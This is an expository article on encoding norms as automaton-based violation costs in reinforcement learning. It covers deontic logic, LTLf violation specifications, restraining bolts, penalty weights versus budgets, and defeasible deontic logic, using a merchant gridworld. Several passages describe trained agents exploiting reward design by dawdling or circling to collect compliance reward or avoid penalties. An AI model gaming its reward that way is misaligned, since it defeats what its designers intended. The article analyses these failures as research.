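# Obligations, permissions and contrary-to-duty duties as automaton costs in reinforcement learning

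## Norms, decision processes and cost budgets

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and punishments, and over many attempts learns the behaviour that brings the largest total. Norms are rules about what someone ought to do, such as traffic laws and table manners, and deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies them. Over the last ten years or so, researchers have tried to combine the two so that an agent learns its task while following a set of norms. The learning algorithm works with numbers, so someone has to decide how to express each norm as a number.

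In a simple computer game, a merchant walks through a forest, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market on the far side. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, where bandits attack. If bandits do attack there, the merchant must surrender its goods. It also must not cut trees, but it may cut one if it isn't carrying any wood yet. The problem is to decide what number should represent each of these rules.

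For the first rule, a fine per entry seems natural. The second is odder because it applies only to a merchant that has broken the first, so any fine for breaking it is added to one already due. The third contains a permission, which nobody can break, so there is nothing to fine. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan trained agents under all of these rules in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024). Their approach to these problems, like those of others, relies on a few definitions from logic and learning theory.

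### What a norm is

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Deontic Logic*, listed the obligatory and the permitted as "deontic modes", alongside "alethic" modes such as the necessary and the possible. The analogy is limited because whatever is necessary is also true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* notes, but people don't always do what is obligatory. For example, some people don't repay their debts even though they ought to.

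An obligation O(α|β) requires α whenever β holds. A prohibition F(α|β) is the obligation of not-α, O(¬α|β). For a rule without conditions, β is ⊤, the statement that is always true. The merchant's first rule is F(at_danger|⊤) and the second is O(unload|at_danger ∧ attack), where ∧ means "and". An agent violates O(α|β) at any moment when β is true and α is false.

A permission can be weak or strong. A weak permission is the absence of a prohibition. For example, the merchant may dig ore out of rocks because no rule bans it. A strong permission is an explicit norm that creates an exception to a prohibition. The merchant's licence to cut a first tree, P(extract|at_tree ∧ ¬has_wood), is a strong permission because it makes an exception to the general ban F(extract|at_tree). A merchant that leaves the tree standing violates no norm, so a permission can't have a violation cost of its own. It can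 affect the total cost only by changing the cost of violating another norm.

These are all regulative norms, which regulate behaviour directly. A constitutive norm is a rule that one thing counts as another in a context. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, states the merchant's second rule as a duty to *negotiate*, and adds a constitutive norm by which unloading one's goods during an attack counts as negotiating. The tree rule needs a longer chain: the merchant ought to be environmentally friendly, deforestation counts as unfriendly, and extracting wood from a tree counts as deforestation. Without those links, the duty to be environmentally friendly would not imply that extracting wood is a violation. The 2024 restraining-bolts paper drops the links and states the duty to unload and the ban on extraction directly. That works for a game with a few rules,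 but a person has to do part of the normative reasoning before the learning starts.

A normative system is a set of norms and a way to resolve conflicts between them. Neufeld writes it as a triple of constitutive norms, regulative norms, and the "defeasibility mechanisms" that let one norm override another, such as weights or a priority ordering. Defeasible deontic logic, a rule-based logic with a working theorem prover, is one way to compute what such a system requires in a given situation.

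Engineers have good tools for keeping learning agents within safety limits, but hard constraints don't fully capture norms. A hard constraint rules out every course of action that breaks it, while a norm describes ideal behaviour and allows for actual behaviour falling short, sometimes with further instructions for that case. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) shows the difference with the merchant, whose way out of the home area leads through a dangerous square. With "never be in danger" as a hard constraint, the merchant can never leave home. Without that constraint, and with only the duty to surrender goods, the best permitted route went through both dangerous areas, including one that the merchant could easily have avoided. Neither version captures "stay out if you can, and if you can't, hand over your goods".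 The duty to hand over the goods is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force when another duty is violated and is familiar to deontic logicians from puzzles by Chisholm and Forrester.

### The merchant as a decision process

Learning theorists describe an environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, the actions A(s) open to the agent in each state s, a function Pr(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). The word "Markov" records an assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A *labelled* Markov decision process adds a function L that attaches to each state the basic statements true there, for instance at_danger or has_ore. Norms often concern actions as well, and the merchant papers handle this in slightly different ways. The 2024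 paper adds the chosen action to the state's labels, while Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), label each pair of state and action. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the agent has several reward functions at once.)

The merchant's game has this form. The map is a grid with a home square on one side and the market on the other. Some squares hold trees, which yield wood, and others hold rocks, which yield ore. The merchant can move north, south, east or west, extract a resource, fight, or unload its inventory. The 2022 version has a separate action for picking up what the merchant has extracted; in the later versions, extracting a resource also picks it up. The merchant may not step straight back to the square it just left.

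Bandits attack the merchant on dangerous squares. The merchant can end the attack by fighting or by unloading, which gives the bandits its goods. It can also try to escape, but the experimenters set the chance of failure to 1, so trying only prolongs the attack. This setting also makes the game fully deterministic.

The merchant earns reward for each resource it gathers and each item it unloads at the market, and is punished for unloading anywhere else. For a cut-down map with one tree, one rock and one dangerous area, Neufeld and colleagues give values of 50 points per extraction, 100 per item sold, and −50 if the merchant's damage reaches its maximum after 15 failed escapes. The duty to surrender goods conflicts with the reward, because the merchant loses the sale and is also punished. Without norms to constrain it, the trained merchant takes the route with the most resources and fights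 in the dangerous areas. It has to cross one of these areas to reach the market. The other lies on a more profitable route that it could skip, so the map is a decent test of whether the agent still respects the first rule after being forced to break it once.

What the agent learns is a policy π, a rule that picks an action in each state (or, in some versions, a probability for each action). The standard measure of a policy is its expected discounted return:

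V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], starting from s₀ = s and following π

Here E is the expected value, t is the time step, starting from 0, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a sale worth 100 points ten steps from now contributes 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 points. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) requires γ to be below 1, which keeps the infinite sum finite. An optimal policy has the highest return from every state.

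The merchant experiments find such a policy by Q-learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step from s to s′ it moves the old estimate a fraction η of the way towards a new one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ R(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The agent needs no model of the environment for this. It only has to try actions and record what follows.

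### Rules about whole histories

Many norms depend on the past. If the merchant must visit the market before sunset, for example, its square and inventory at nightfall may not show whether it did. A reward R(s, a) based only on the current state and action cannot express such a rule.

Linear temporal logic can describe histories. A formula in this logic is true or false of a trace, meaning a sequence of label sets, one per time step. The version on finite traces, LTLf for short, suits games and tasks that end. Besides the usual "not", "and" and "or" it has these operators:

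- ○φ ("next"): φ is true at the following step. At the last step of a trace this is false, because no step follows.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.
- ◇φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later step.
- □φ ("always"): φ is true now and at every later step.

◇φ is shorthand for ⊤ U φ, and □φ for ¬◇¬φ. The formula ◇at_market is true of every game in which the merchant reaches the market, and □¬at_danger is true of every game in which it avoids danger throughout. Because every game ends, a formula such as ◇at_market can be shown to be false. If the trace could go on forever, no number of steps without reaching a market would be enough to show this.

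Neufeld and colleagues (2022) argue that temporal logic cannot simply be given an operator meaning "it is obligatory that". Suppose a temporal formula stood for O(α|β) and was true of exactly those traces that comply with it. Its negation would have to mean "α is not obligatory when β", which is a weak permission. Nothing can violate a permission, so every trace complies with the negation, which makes the negation true of every trace. Any trace that complies with the obligation would then make both the formula and its negation true, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that complying with a permission amounts to making a formula true, and a defender of temporal logic could reject that assumption. But even a defender can accept the practical conclusion, which is to use the logic to describe the histories in which someone keeps or breaks an obligation, rather than to express the obligation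 itself.

A learning agent needs to track a formula about a whole trace step by step, which it can do with a deterministic finite automaton. The automaton has a finite set of states Q, an input alphabet Σ (here, the possible label sets), a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and input, a starting state q₀ and a set F of final states. It accepts a trace if it is in a state in F after processing the whole trace. For every LTLf formula, there is an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

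The formula ◇at_danger, true as soon as the merchant has broken its first rule, needs only two states:

| Current state | Next state if at_danger is absent | Next state if at_danger is present |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | q₀ | q₁ |
| q₁ (final) | q₁ | q₁ |

Suppose the merchant starts at home, goes to a tree, enters a dangerous square and then reaches a rock. The automaton begins in q₀, stays there for the first two steps, moves to q₁ at the third, and remains in q₁ at the fourth. The automaton's current state holds everything about the past that matters to this one rule. If the learning algorithm adds that state to the game state, the Markov assumption holds again and Q-learning works as before.

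### From sanction to number

The idea of defining duty through what follows its breach is much older than reinforcement learning. In 1958 the logician Alan Ross Anderson published "A reduction of deontic logic to alethic modal logic" in the journal *Mind*. It followed a report of his from 1956, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* also credit Stig Kanger, whose related work circulated as a typescript in 1950. Anderson's move was to drop "ought" as a basic notion and define it from "necessarily" and an unspecified sanction, s:

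"p is obligatory" means: necessarily, if not-p, then s

Timothy Smiley's *Relative necessity* gives the same definition in terms of acts. An act is forbidden if committing it entails the sanction, and obligatory if omitting it does. Anderson later changed the kind of "if" he used. According to Lokhorst's *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (2008), Anderson's 1967 system defines "A is obligatory" as ¬A → V, where V is "the violation" or "the bad thing" and the arrow is relevant implication, a stricter connective than the ordinary "if".

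Using a single sanction s also requires the assumption that s can be avoided. If s were inevitable, "if not-p, then s" would hold for every p, so everything would be obligatory, and so would its opposite. The merchant under attack faces a local version of this problem. It is already in a dangerous area, so the sanction is already due, and because s is the only sanction, fighting adds no further penalty.

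The learning researchers avoid this by giving each norm its own sanction. Neufeld and colleagues describe their approach as Andersonian because they write down the condition under which a norm is violated and link it to an individual, numerical penalty. A merchant that enters danger and then fights incurs two penalties, and one that enters and surrenders incurs one. A numerical penalty can also be outweighed, so an agent that stands to gain 60 from a violation will accept a penalty of 50. No gain could outweigh Anderson's sanction, because it has no size.

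### A weight or a limit

Suppose that for each norm i there is a violation cost Cᵢ(s, a), equal to 1 when an automaton signals a violation and 0 otherwise. This is the convention in the 2025 paper by Neufeld and colleagues. One way to use the cost is to multiply it by a fixed penalty weight wᵢ and subtract the result from the reward:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − Σᵢ wᵢ Cᵢ(s, a)

The agent then learns as usual with R′ in place of R. The 2024 paper uses this method, with weights found by trial and error.

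The other way is to leave the reward alone and set a budget dᵢ for each cost. This turns the problem into a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ for every i

Costs are discounted at the same rate as rewards. With γ = 0.9, a violation at the first step uses 1 unit of the budget, while the same violation ten steps later uses only 0.35.

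The prices from the cut-down map show how penalty weights and budgets differ. Suppose a side trip through a dangerous square brings in one extra piece of ore, worth 50 points on extraction and 100 at the market, and ignore discounting. With a penalty weight of 200, the merchant stays out, because the trip earns only 150. If the market price of ore rises to 200, the trip earns 250 and the merchant goes in, although the norm has not changed. With a budget of 0 violations, the merchant stays out whatever the price. But if the only road to the market crosses a dangerous square, no policy that reaches the market meets that budget. The weighted version still gives a usable policy, which is to cross once if the goods are worth the penalty and skip the side trip. Setting a weight therefore requires knowing roughly how much the agent can earn by violating the norm, while setting a budget requires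 knowing how many violations the environment makes unavoidable.

Neufeld's dissertation describes an intermediate method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which ranks the objectives by priority and gives all but the last a threshold. In each state, the agent treats all actions that reach the top objective's threshold as equally good, then uses the next objective to choose among them. Applied to violations, the threshold resembles a budget, except that the agent applies it afresh in every state instead of once for the whole run. If no action reaches the threshold, the agent takes whichever comes closest, so a merchant with only dangerous squares ahead would still have a move to make.

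## Turning an obligation into an automaton that counts violations

Penalty weights and budgets both use violation costs, so both need a way to detect violations as they happen. Neufeld and colleagues build the detector from temporal logic. Logicians have disagreed about whether temporal logic can handle norms, which is why the formulas in this method describe violations instead of stating duties.

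### Describing a breach instead of stating a duty

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, tested temporal logic on an invented Privacy Act with three sections. The Act forbids collecting personal information without a court order. It excuses an illegal collection if the collector destroys the information before accessing it. It also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

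Governatori wrote obligation as "always" (□). Most deontic logics define "permitted" as "not obligatory not to", which in temporal logic is ¬□¬, so permission became "eventually" (◇). The permission to collect personal information under a court order becomes order → ◇personal. Taken literally, this means that if there is a court order, someone will eventually collect the information. The ban on medical information becomes □¬personal → □¬medical.

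Suppose that a company with no court order collects personal and medical information at the same moment, and destroys the personal information a moment later. All of Governatori's formulas are true of this trace. The formula banning the collection of medical information is true only because the company did collect personal information, which makes the "if" part false. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it had no permission to collect medical information either. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed that the medical collection was illegal.

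The fault lies in the translation, replied Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*. A permission to do something doesn't mean that anyone will do it. They proposed formulas that sort traces instead. A trace breaks the Act if it satisfies

◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroyed)))

A trace satisfies this formula if, at some moment without a court order, someone collects medical information, or collects personal information and never destroys it. Traces with no illegal collection satisfy a second formula. Traces where the only illegal collections are of personal information that the collector later destroys satisfy a third. Every trace satisfies exactly one of the three formulas, and the company's trace satisfies the first, the one for violations.

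Governatori had already granted that someone could sort traces like this, but called it useless because people would first have to work out which norms apply when, and because a system checked against formulas derived from its own lawful traces would always pass. The second objection has little force in reinforcement learning, where the formula has to score behaviour that nobody has listed beforehand. The first is fair. The formula above has no term for permission because Alechina and colleagues worked out themselves that "unless permitted to collect personal information" amounts to "unless there is a court order". If lawmakers added consent as another ground for permission, somebody would have to rewrite the formula.

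In their 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues call the two projects explicit and implicit representation. Explicit representation is the search for an operator that means "obligatory". Their proof, which starts from the fact that nobody can violate a permission, is meant to apply to every such operator, not only Governatori's □. Its only assumption about the environment is that an agent can comply with at least one obligation.

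The aim of implicit representation is to find a *compliance specification*, a formula true of exactly the traces that comply with a norm. For O(α|β), this formula is □(β → α). Its negation, ◇(β ∧ ¬α), means that the agent broke the rule at some point, not that the rule doesn't exist, so the contradiction in the proof doesn't arise.

### Formulas for three kinds of obligation

Negating a compliance specification gives a violation specification, which becomes true exactly when the agent violates the norm. Neufeld and colleagues give one for each of three kinds of obligation. A punctual obligation applies moment by moment, like the merchant's duty to stay out of danger. A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep α true from the trigger β until a deadline δ. An achievement obligation requires the agent to make α true at least once before its deadline.

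| Kind of obligation | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | □(β → α) | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | □(β → ¬(¬δ U ¬α)) | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement | □(β → ¬(¬α U δ)) | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

The "until" operator determines what counts as a violation at the step when the deadline arrives. For a maintenance obligation, ¬δ U ¬α is true if α fails at some step and the deadline has not come at any earlier step, so the agent must still keep α true at the deadline step. For an achievement obligation, ¬α U δ is true if the deadline arrives and α was false at every earlier step since the trigger, so an agent that first achieves α at the deadline step is too late.

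(Permissions get an *exception specification* of the same ◇ form, which cancels the cost of a violation.)

### An automaton for reaching the market by sunset

One of the merchant's norms is an achievement obligation: once it is at home, it must visit the market before sunset. The violation specification is

◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown))

The automaton for this formula needs three states. In q₀ the merchant owes no visit to the market, and in q₁ it owes one. The automaton enters the final state, q₂, if the sun goes down while the merchant still owes a visit.

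| Current state | Labels at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | no at_home | q₀ |
| q₀ | at_home, no sundown | q₁ |
| q₀ | at_home and sundown | q₂ |
| q₁ | neither at_market nor sundown | q₁ |
| q₁ | at_market, no sundown | q₀ |
| q₁ | sundown | q₂ |
| q₂ | any | q₂ |

The automaton signals a violation at every step where its move ends in q₂. Suppose the merchant sets off from home, stops for ore, runs into bandits, and is still among the trees at sunset:

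| Step | Labels | Move | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at_home | q₀ → q₁ | 0 |
| 1 | at_rock | q₁ → q₁ | 0 |
| 2 | at_danger, attack | q₁ → q₁ | 0 |
| 3 | at_tree, sundown | q₁ → q₂ | 1 |
| 4 | at_market, sundown | q₂ → q₂ | 1 |

If the merchant had reached the market at step 2, the automaton would have returned to q₀ and charged nothing at sunset. The automaton is right to charge the merchant at step 3 but wrong to charge it again at step 4, because the merchant has missed only one deadline. The automaton would go on charging it at every step until the game ended.

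### Joining the automata to the game

The learning agent has to know which state each automaton is in, and the product process supplies this information. Its states have the form (q₁, …, q_N, s), with one automaton state for each of the N norms and one state of the game:

S′ = Q₁ × … × Q_N × S

When the agent takes action a in state s, the game moves to s′ with its usual probability Pr(s, a, s′). Each automaton reads the labels L(s, a) and makes the one move that its transition function allows. Any other combination of automaton moves has probability 0. The violation cost for norm i depends only on the current product state and the action:

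Cᵢ = 1 if δᵢ(qᵢ, L(s, a)) is a final state, and 0 otherwise

(Here δᵢ is the automaton's transition function, and not a deadline.)

The product process doesn't have to be built in advance, because during training a small program looks up each automaton's next state in a table and passes it to the agent along with the state of the game. This design comes from De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), who called it a restraining bolt in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. In their version, the agent sees the states of the automata but not the facts that trigger their transitions. For example, a robot that serves drinks at a party must not give alcohol to minors, but only the bolt has data on the guests' ages.

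The unwanted charge at step 4 arises because every violation specification begins with ◇. Once such a formula is true it stays true, so the automaton never leaves its final state. For the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant would pay at every step after its first entry, whether or not it was still in danger. As Neufeld and colleagues note, a merchant forced through one dangerous area would then have no reason to avoid the next. They therefore reset the automaton after each violation, and their 2025 paper writes the resets into the transition function of the product process:

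- After a violation of a punctual or achievement obligation, the automaton goes back to its starting state.
- After a violation of a maintenance obligation, it goes back to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation stays in force until the deadline and the agent can violate it again.

The automaton resets immediately, without new input. In the example, it signals the violation at step 3 and returns to q₀, and the merchant's late arrival at step 4 does not add to the violation count.

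For punctual obligations, the resets make the automaton almost redundant. The automaton for ◇(β ∧ ¬α) has only a starting state and a final state, so the resets keep it in its starting state. The violation cost is 1 at every step where β is true and α is false. The agent needs an automaton's memory only for norms whose violation depends on more than one step, such as those with deadlines.

### Testing the resets on overlapping triggers

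Earlier logics also had trouble with repeated violations, as *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) explains. One system numbered violations by norm, so it could record that someone had broken a norm but not that they had broken it twice. Another could not represent a recurring duty, such as paying rent.

Resetting the automaton after each violation works well for the simplest rent obligation, where the duty to pay begins on the first day of each month and the deadline is the last day. If a tenant never pays, the automaton signals a violation on 31 January, returns to its starting state, and registers the new trigger on 1 February. After twelve months, it has counted twelve violations.

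The count can be wrong when a new trigger arrives before the duty created by the previous one has been fulfilled or violated. Suppose the merchant must make a delivery before sunset for every order it takes, and it takes two orders in one day. State q₁ records only that some delivery is outstanding, so the automaton counts one violation if the merchant delivers nothing and none if it fills only one order. The same automaton counts correctly for visits to the market, because a merchant that passes through its home square twice in a day still needs to make only one visit. Whether two triggers create one duty or two depends on the norm, and the formula cannot express the difference.

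A trigger can also get lost if it arrives at the same step as a violation. Suppose the tenant must pay before the first day of the next month, so that each first day is both the deadline for the old rent and the trigger for the new. The standard achievement formula fails here, because it counts a violation whenever trigger and deadline coincide, even for a tenant who always pays. An extra "next" operator fixes that:

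◇(first_day ∧ ○(¬paid U first_day))

Suppose a tenant never pays. On 1 January the automaton registers that rent is due. On 1 February it signals a violation and returns to its starting state, but it has already read that day's labels, so it never registers the February rent. It registers the March rent on 1 March and signals a violation on 1 April. Over twelve unpaid months it counts only six violations. One fix is to have the automaton read the same day's labels again from its starting state after each violation.

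With maintenance obligations, the reset rule can miscount violations even if there is only one trigger. Suppose a guard must keep a door shut from the moment an alarm sounds until the all-clear, and the alarm label is true for a single step. If the guard shuts the door at once but then leaves it open for the next four steps, the automaton counts four violations. If the guard leaves it open for all five steps, the automaton counts only one, even though the guard has behaved worse. The first violation in this case occurs at the trigger step, when the automaton is still in its starting state. The reset returns it to that state, so it has no record that the obligation is in force and doesn't count the remaining four violations.

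The opposite error occurs at the deadline. If the door is open at the all-clear step, the reset returns the automaton to the state where the obligation is active, and the guard can keep incurring costs after the duty has ended. Both errors would disappear if, after each signal, the automaton moved to the state it would have reached had the agent complied at that step. None of the restraining-bolt experiments with the merchant uses a maintenance obligation, so they could not have exposed the problem.

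Mellema and Dignum avoid such mix-ups by labelling each violation with the norm, the agent, the time the obligation began and the time of the violation. Two unfilled orders taken at different times then produce two different violations. Other systems they review create a new instance of a norm after each violation. A learning agent could use the same idea, but the automaton would need a separate state for each number of open orders, and that number would need an upper limit to keep the automaton finite. The violation cost would also need to be able to exceed 1 in a single step.

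### Why paying for compliance fails

The original restraining bolt adds reward instead of subtracting it. Each formula has a positive reward r, which the agent receives at every step where the formula's automaton is in a final state. This works well for tasks. De Giacomo and colleagues used it to train an agent playing the video game Breakout to clear the columns of bricks from left to right.

Rewarding compliance works badly for conditional norms. The compliance specification □(β → α) is true as long as β stays false, so the agent collects the reward r even while the norm is not in force. When Neufeld and colleagues tried this, their agents went round in circles to prolong the game and collect more reward.

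They illustrate the problem on the cut-down map with one tree, one rock and one dangerous area. The merchant starts in the dangerous area, the norm is the ban on extracting wood, and extracting and selling earn 50 and 100 points as before. Consider three policies:

- *Obey*: the merchant extracts ore at step 2 and sells it at step 10.
- *Cut*: it also extracts wood at step 4, and loses that step's reward for compliance.
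- *Dawdle*: it keeps trying to escape from the bandits until its damage reaches the maximum, which costs it 50 points at step 15.

The values of these policies are:

V(Obey) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

V(Cut) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

V(Dawdle) = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

Obey beats Cut if rγ⁴ is greater than 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰, which means r > 50 + 100γ⁶. With γ = 0.9, r has to be above 103.14. Obey beats Dawdle if

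r < (50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵) / (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴)

With γ = 0.9 this is 85.66 / 1.428, so r must be below 59.99. Protecting the tree requires r above 103.14, so any reward large enough to protect it also makes the merchant abandon its trade.

The lower bound assumes that a merchant that cuts the tree loses r only once, as it would if the automaton reset after the violation. The original bolt never resets, and □(at_tree → ¬extract) stays false after one violation, so the merchant would lose r at every step from step 4 on. Obey would then beat Cut for any r above 22.01, and a reward of 40 would produce the right behaviour. But this works only because the bandits end the dawdling after 15 attempts. If the merchant could dawdle forever without penalty, r would also have to be below 21.61, and again no value would work. The numbers in the published example are therefore weaker evidence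 of the underlying problem than they appear, though the problem is real.

The formulas used by De Giacomo and colleagues can refer to a special label, *Done*, that marks the end of the game, so the agent can receive its reward once, at the end. That would remove the incentive to dawdle. It would also make the reward all-or-nothing, so after one violation, further violations would not reduce it.

A normative restraining bolt instead penalizes violations. It is a set of violation specifications, each with a penalty weight that is subtracted from the agent's reward whenever the automaton signals a violation. In the example, Obey is then worth 75.37 and Dawdle −10.29, whatever the weight. The weight must still be above 103.14 for Obey to beat Cut, but it no longer has an upper limit.

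The difference comes from a constant reward r for every step of the game. If C is the violation cost, rewarding each compliant step gives r(1 − C) = r − rC, where −rC is the same penalty that a normative restraining bolt imposes. The extra r would make no difference if all games had the same length, but the merchant can decide how long its game lasts.

Penalties can still give an agent a reason to stall. When Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant only the ban on dangerous areas, on a map where every route to the market crosses one, it avoided the penalty by circling near its home until the game timed out. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how much the ban is supposed to matter. A designer who wants the merchant to trade anyway has to lower the ban's weight or add another norm.

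Later versions of the bolt keep the penalties. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) develops a version that allows violations when the values behind the norms justify them.

### What the agent minimises

In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues call a policy *maximally compliant* if, from every state of the product process, it does as well as possible on every norm's violation cost at once. They prove that such a policy minimises the expected discounted count of violations for every norm i, E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ], which is the same sum that a budget limits. The agent's objective for norm i is the negative of this sum, so maximising the objective minimises the sum. The theorem therefore depends on the automata counting violations correctly. For the tenant above, a maximally compliant policy would minimise a count that misses half of the unpaid months.

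A maximally compliant policy may not exist. The paper proves that one exists if every state of the product process offers at least one action that is optimal for all the norms. This condition fails in dilemmas. Suppose the merchant must reach the market before sunset and must also stay out of danger, but every route to the market crosses a dangerous square. The merchant can avoid danger by staying near home, but that violates the sunset norm. No policy is best for both norms, so someone has to rank them. Even when a maximally compliant policy exists, the theorem doesn't specify which penalty weights will lead the agent to it, and finding them takes a separate computation.

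Even without dilemmas, minimizing the discounted count does not always minimize the number of violations. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 20 weighs 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Sixteen consecutive violations, from step 20 to step 35, add up to 0.99, so an agent would choose them over a single violation at step 0, which weighs 1.

Discounting also favors delaying violations. If the merchant has to cross a dangerous square, the violation weighs 0.59 at step 5 and 0.12 at step 20, so a maximally compliant merchant would put off the crossing for as long as it could. In practice, the reward for selling goods discourages delay, since a late sale is worth less too. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the distortion. De Giacomo and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0.999, so a violation at step 20 still weighs 0.98.

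### How the product process grows

Each automaton multiplies the number of states that the agent may have to learn about. If automaton i has nᵢ states, the product process has

|S| × n₁ × n₂ × … × n_N

states. For a game with 1,000 states and ten norms like the one about sunset, each with a three-state automaton, this comes to 1,000 × 3¹⁰, or about 59 million.

Resets reduce this figure to about 1 million. An automaton that resets never stays in its final state, so each of the ten contributes a factor of 2 instead of 3. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) describe the growth as exponential in the number of norms. With resets, that is true of norms with deadlines but not of punctual norms, which each contribute a factor of 1 and so add no states.

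A single automaton can also be very large. In the worst case, its number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Its size depends mostly on how many temporal operators the formula has and how deeply they are nested, and most everyday norms need only a few operators. Many combinations of automaton states and game states also never occur in play. But ordinary Q-learning stores a separate value for every state and action, and with enough deadlines the table becomes too big to fill in. The 2026 paper replaces the table with a neural network that receives the automata's states as extra inputs.

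## Deriving costs from defeasible deontic logic

A violation specification must contain every definition and exception that affects a norm, so each new exception means rewriting a formula. Defeasible deontic logic keeps every norm as a separate rule. A theorem prover combines the rules with the facts of the current situation and derives what is obligatory. The agent's violation cost follows from the prover's conclusions.

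### A rule base for a red light

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses an example from traffic law. A car must not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right on red if that is safe. The rule base below adds a police officer who can order the car to wait.

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r1: turn_right →C proceed | Turning right counts as proceeding. |
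| r2: ⇒C ¬proceed | A car is not proceeding unless something shows that it is. |
| r3: red ⇒O ¬proceed | At a red light, a car must not proceed. |
| r4: red, turn_right, clear ⇝O proceed | A car may turn right on red if the way is clear. |
| r5: officer_stop ⇒O ¬proceed | If an officer signals stop, a car must not proceed. |

The letter C marks a constitutive rule, which establishes a fact, and O marks a regulative rule, which establishes an obligation. The arrows stand for three kinds of rule:

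- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless a conflicting rule or fact overrides it.
- A defeater (⇝) can block an opposing conclusion but cannot establish one of its own, which makes it suitable for strong permissions.

A superiority relation settles conflicts between rules. Here r5 > r4, so the officer's signal overrides the permission to turn.

An obligation to do p is definitely provable if it follows from facts and strict rules alone. Otherwise, according to Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, it is defeasibly provable if three conditions hold:

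1. Some strict or defeasible rule supports the obligation, and all of that rule's conditions are provable.
2. Facts and strict rules alone do not prove the opposite obligation.
3. Every rule for the opposite, including defeaters, either has a condition that fails or loses to a stronger rule for p whose conditions are all provable.

Suppose that the light is red, the way is clear, an officer signals stop, and the car turns right anyway. The prover can show that the car was obliged not to proceed:

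1. Rule r3 supports the obligation, because the light is red.
2. No fact or strict rule makes proceeding obligatory. (Rule r1 is strict, but it only establishes the fact that the car is proceeding.)
3. The only regulative rule on the other side is r4. All its conditions are true, but r5 also applies and is stronger.

The obligation is therefore provable, but whether the car complied is a separate question of fact. The car turned right, so r1 proves that it proceeded. Because r1 is strict, it overrides the default in r2, and the prover cannot show that the car did not proceed.

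This combination is what Neufeld's 2024 paper defines as a violation. For a state s and an action a, the set of violations is

viol(s, a) = { ¬p : O(p) is provable, but p is not }

The facts for this calculation are the labels true in s, the negations of the other labels, and the statement that the agent takes action a. In the example, p is "the car does not proceed".

If the officer leaves, r5 no longer applies and nothing defeats r4. The obligation is no longer provable, so the same right turn is not a violation. If the car waits at the light, the obligation holds, but r2 implies that the car is not proceeding, so waiting is not a violation either.

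Rule r2 is necessary, though it looks obvious, because a violation occurs whenever the prover fails to show that the agent complied. Without r2, the prover could never show that a waiting car is not proceeding, so the car would violate the ban by standing still. Ordinary labels don't have this problem, because the translation adds "not in danger" to the facts whenever the danger label is absent. Abstract concepts need a default, such as the one in Neufeld and colleagues' 2022 rules for the merchant, who counts as environmentally friendly until proven otherwise.

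Constitutive rules are also the reason for testing compliance with the whole normative system rather than with one norm at a time. In Neufeld's example, violating patient privacy is forbidden and, under a constitutive rule, opening a certain file counts as violating it. The ban doesn't mention files, and the constitutive rule contains no obligation, so the prover needs both to derive a violation from the fact that the file has been opened.

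### The normative supervisor

Researchers first used defeasible deontic logic with learning agents to filter the agents' actions. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached the theorem prover SPINdle to an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man. In this arcade game, the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After swallowing a special pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for extra points, but the experimenters forbade the agent to do so.

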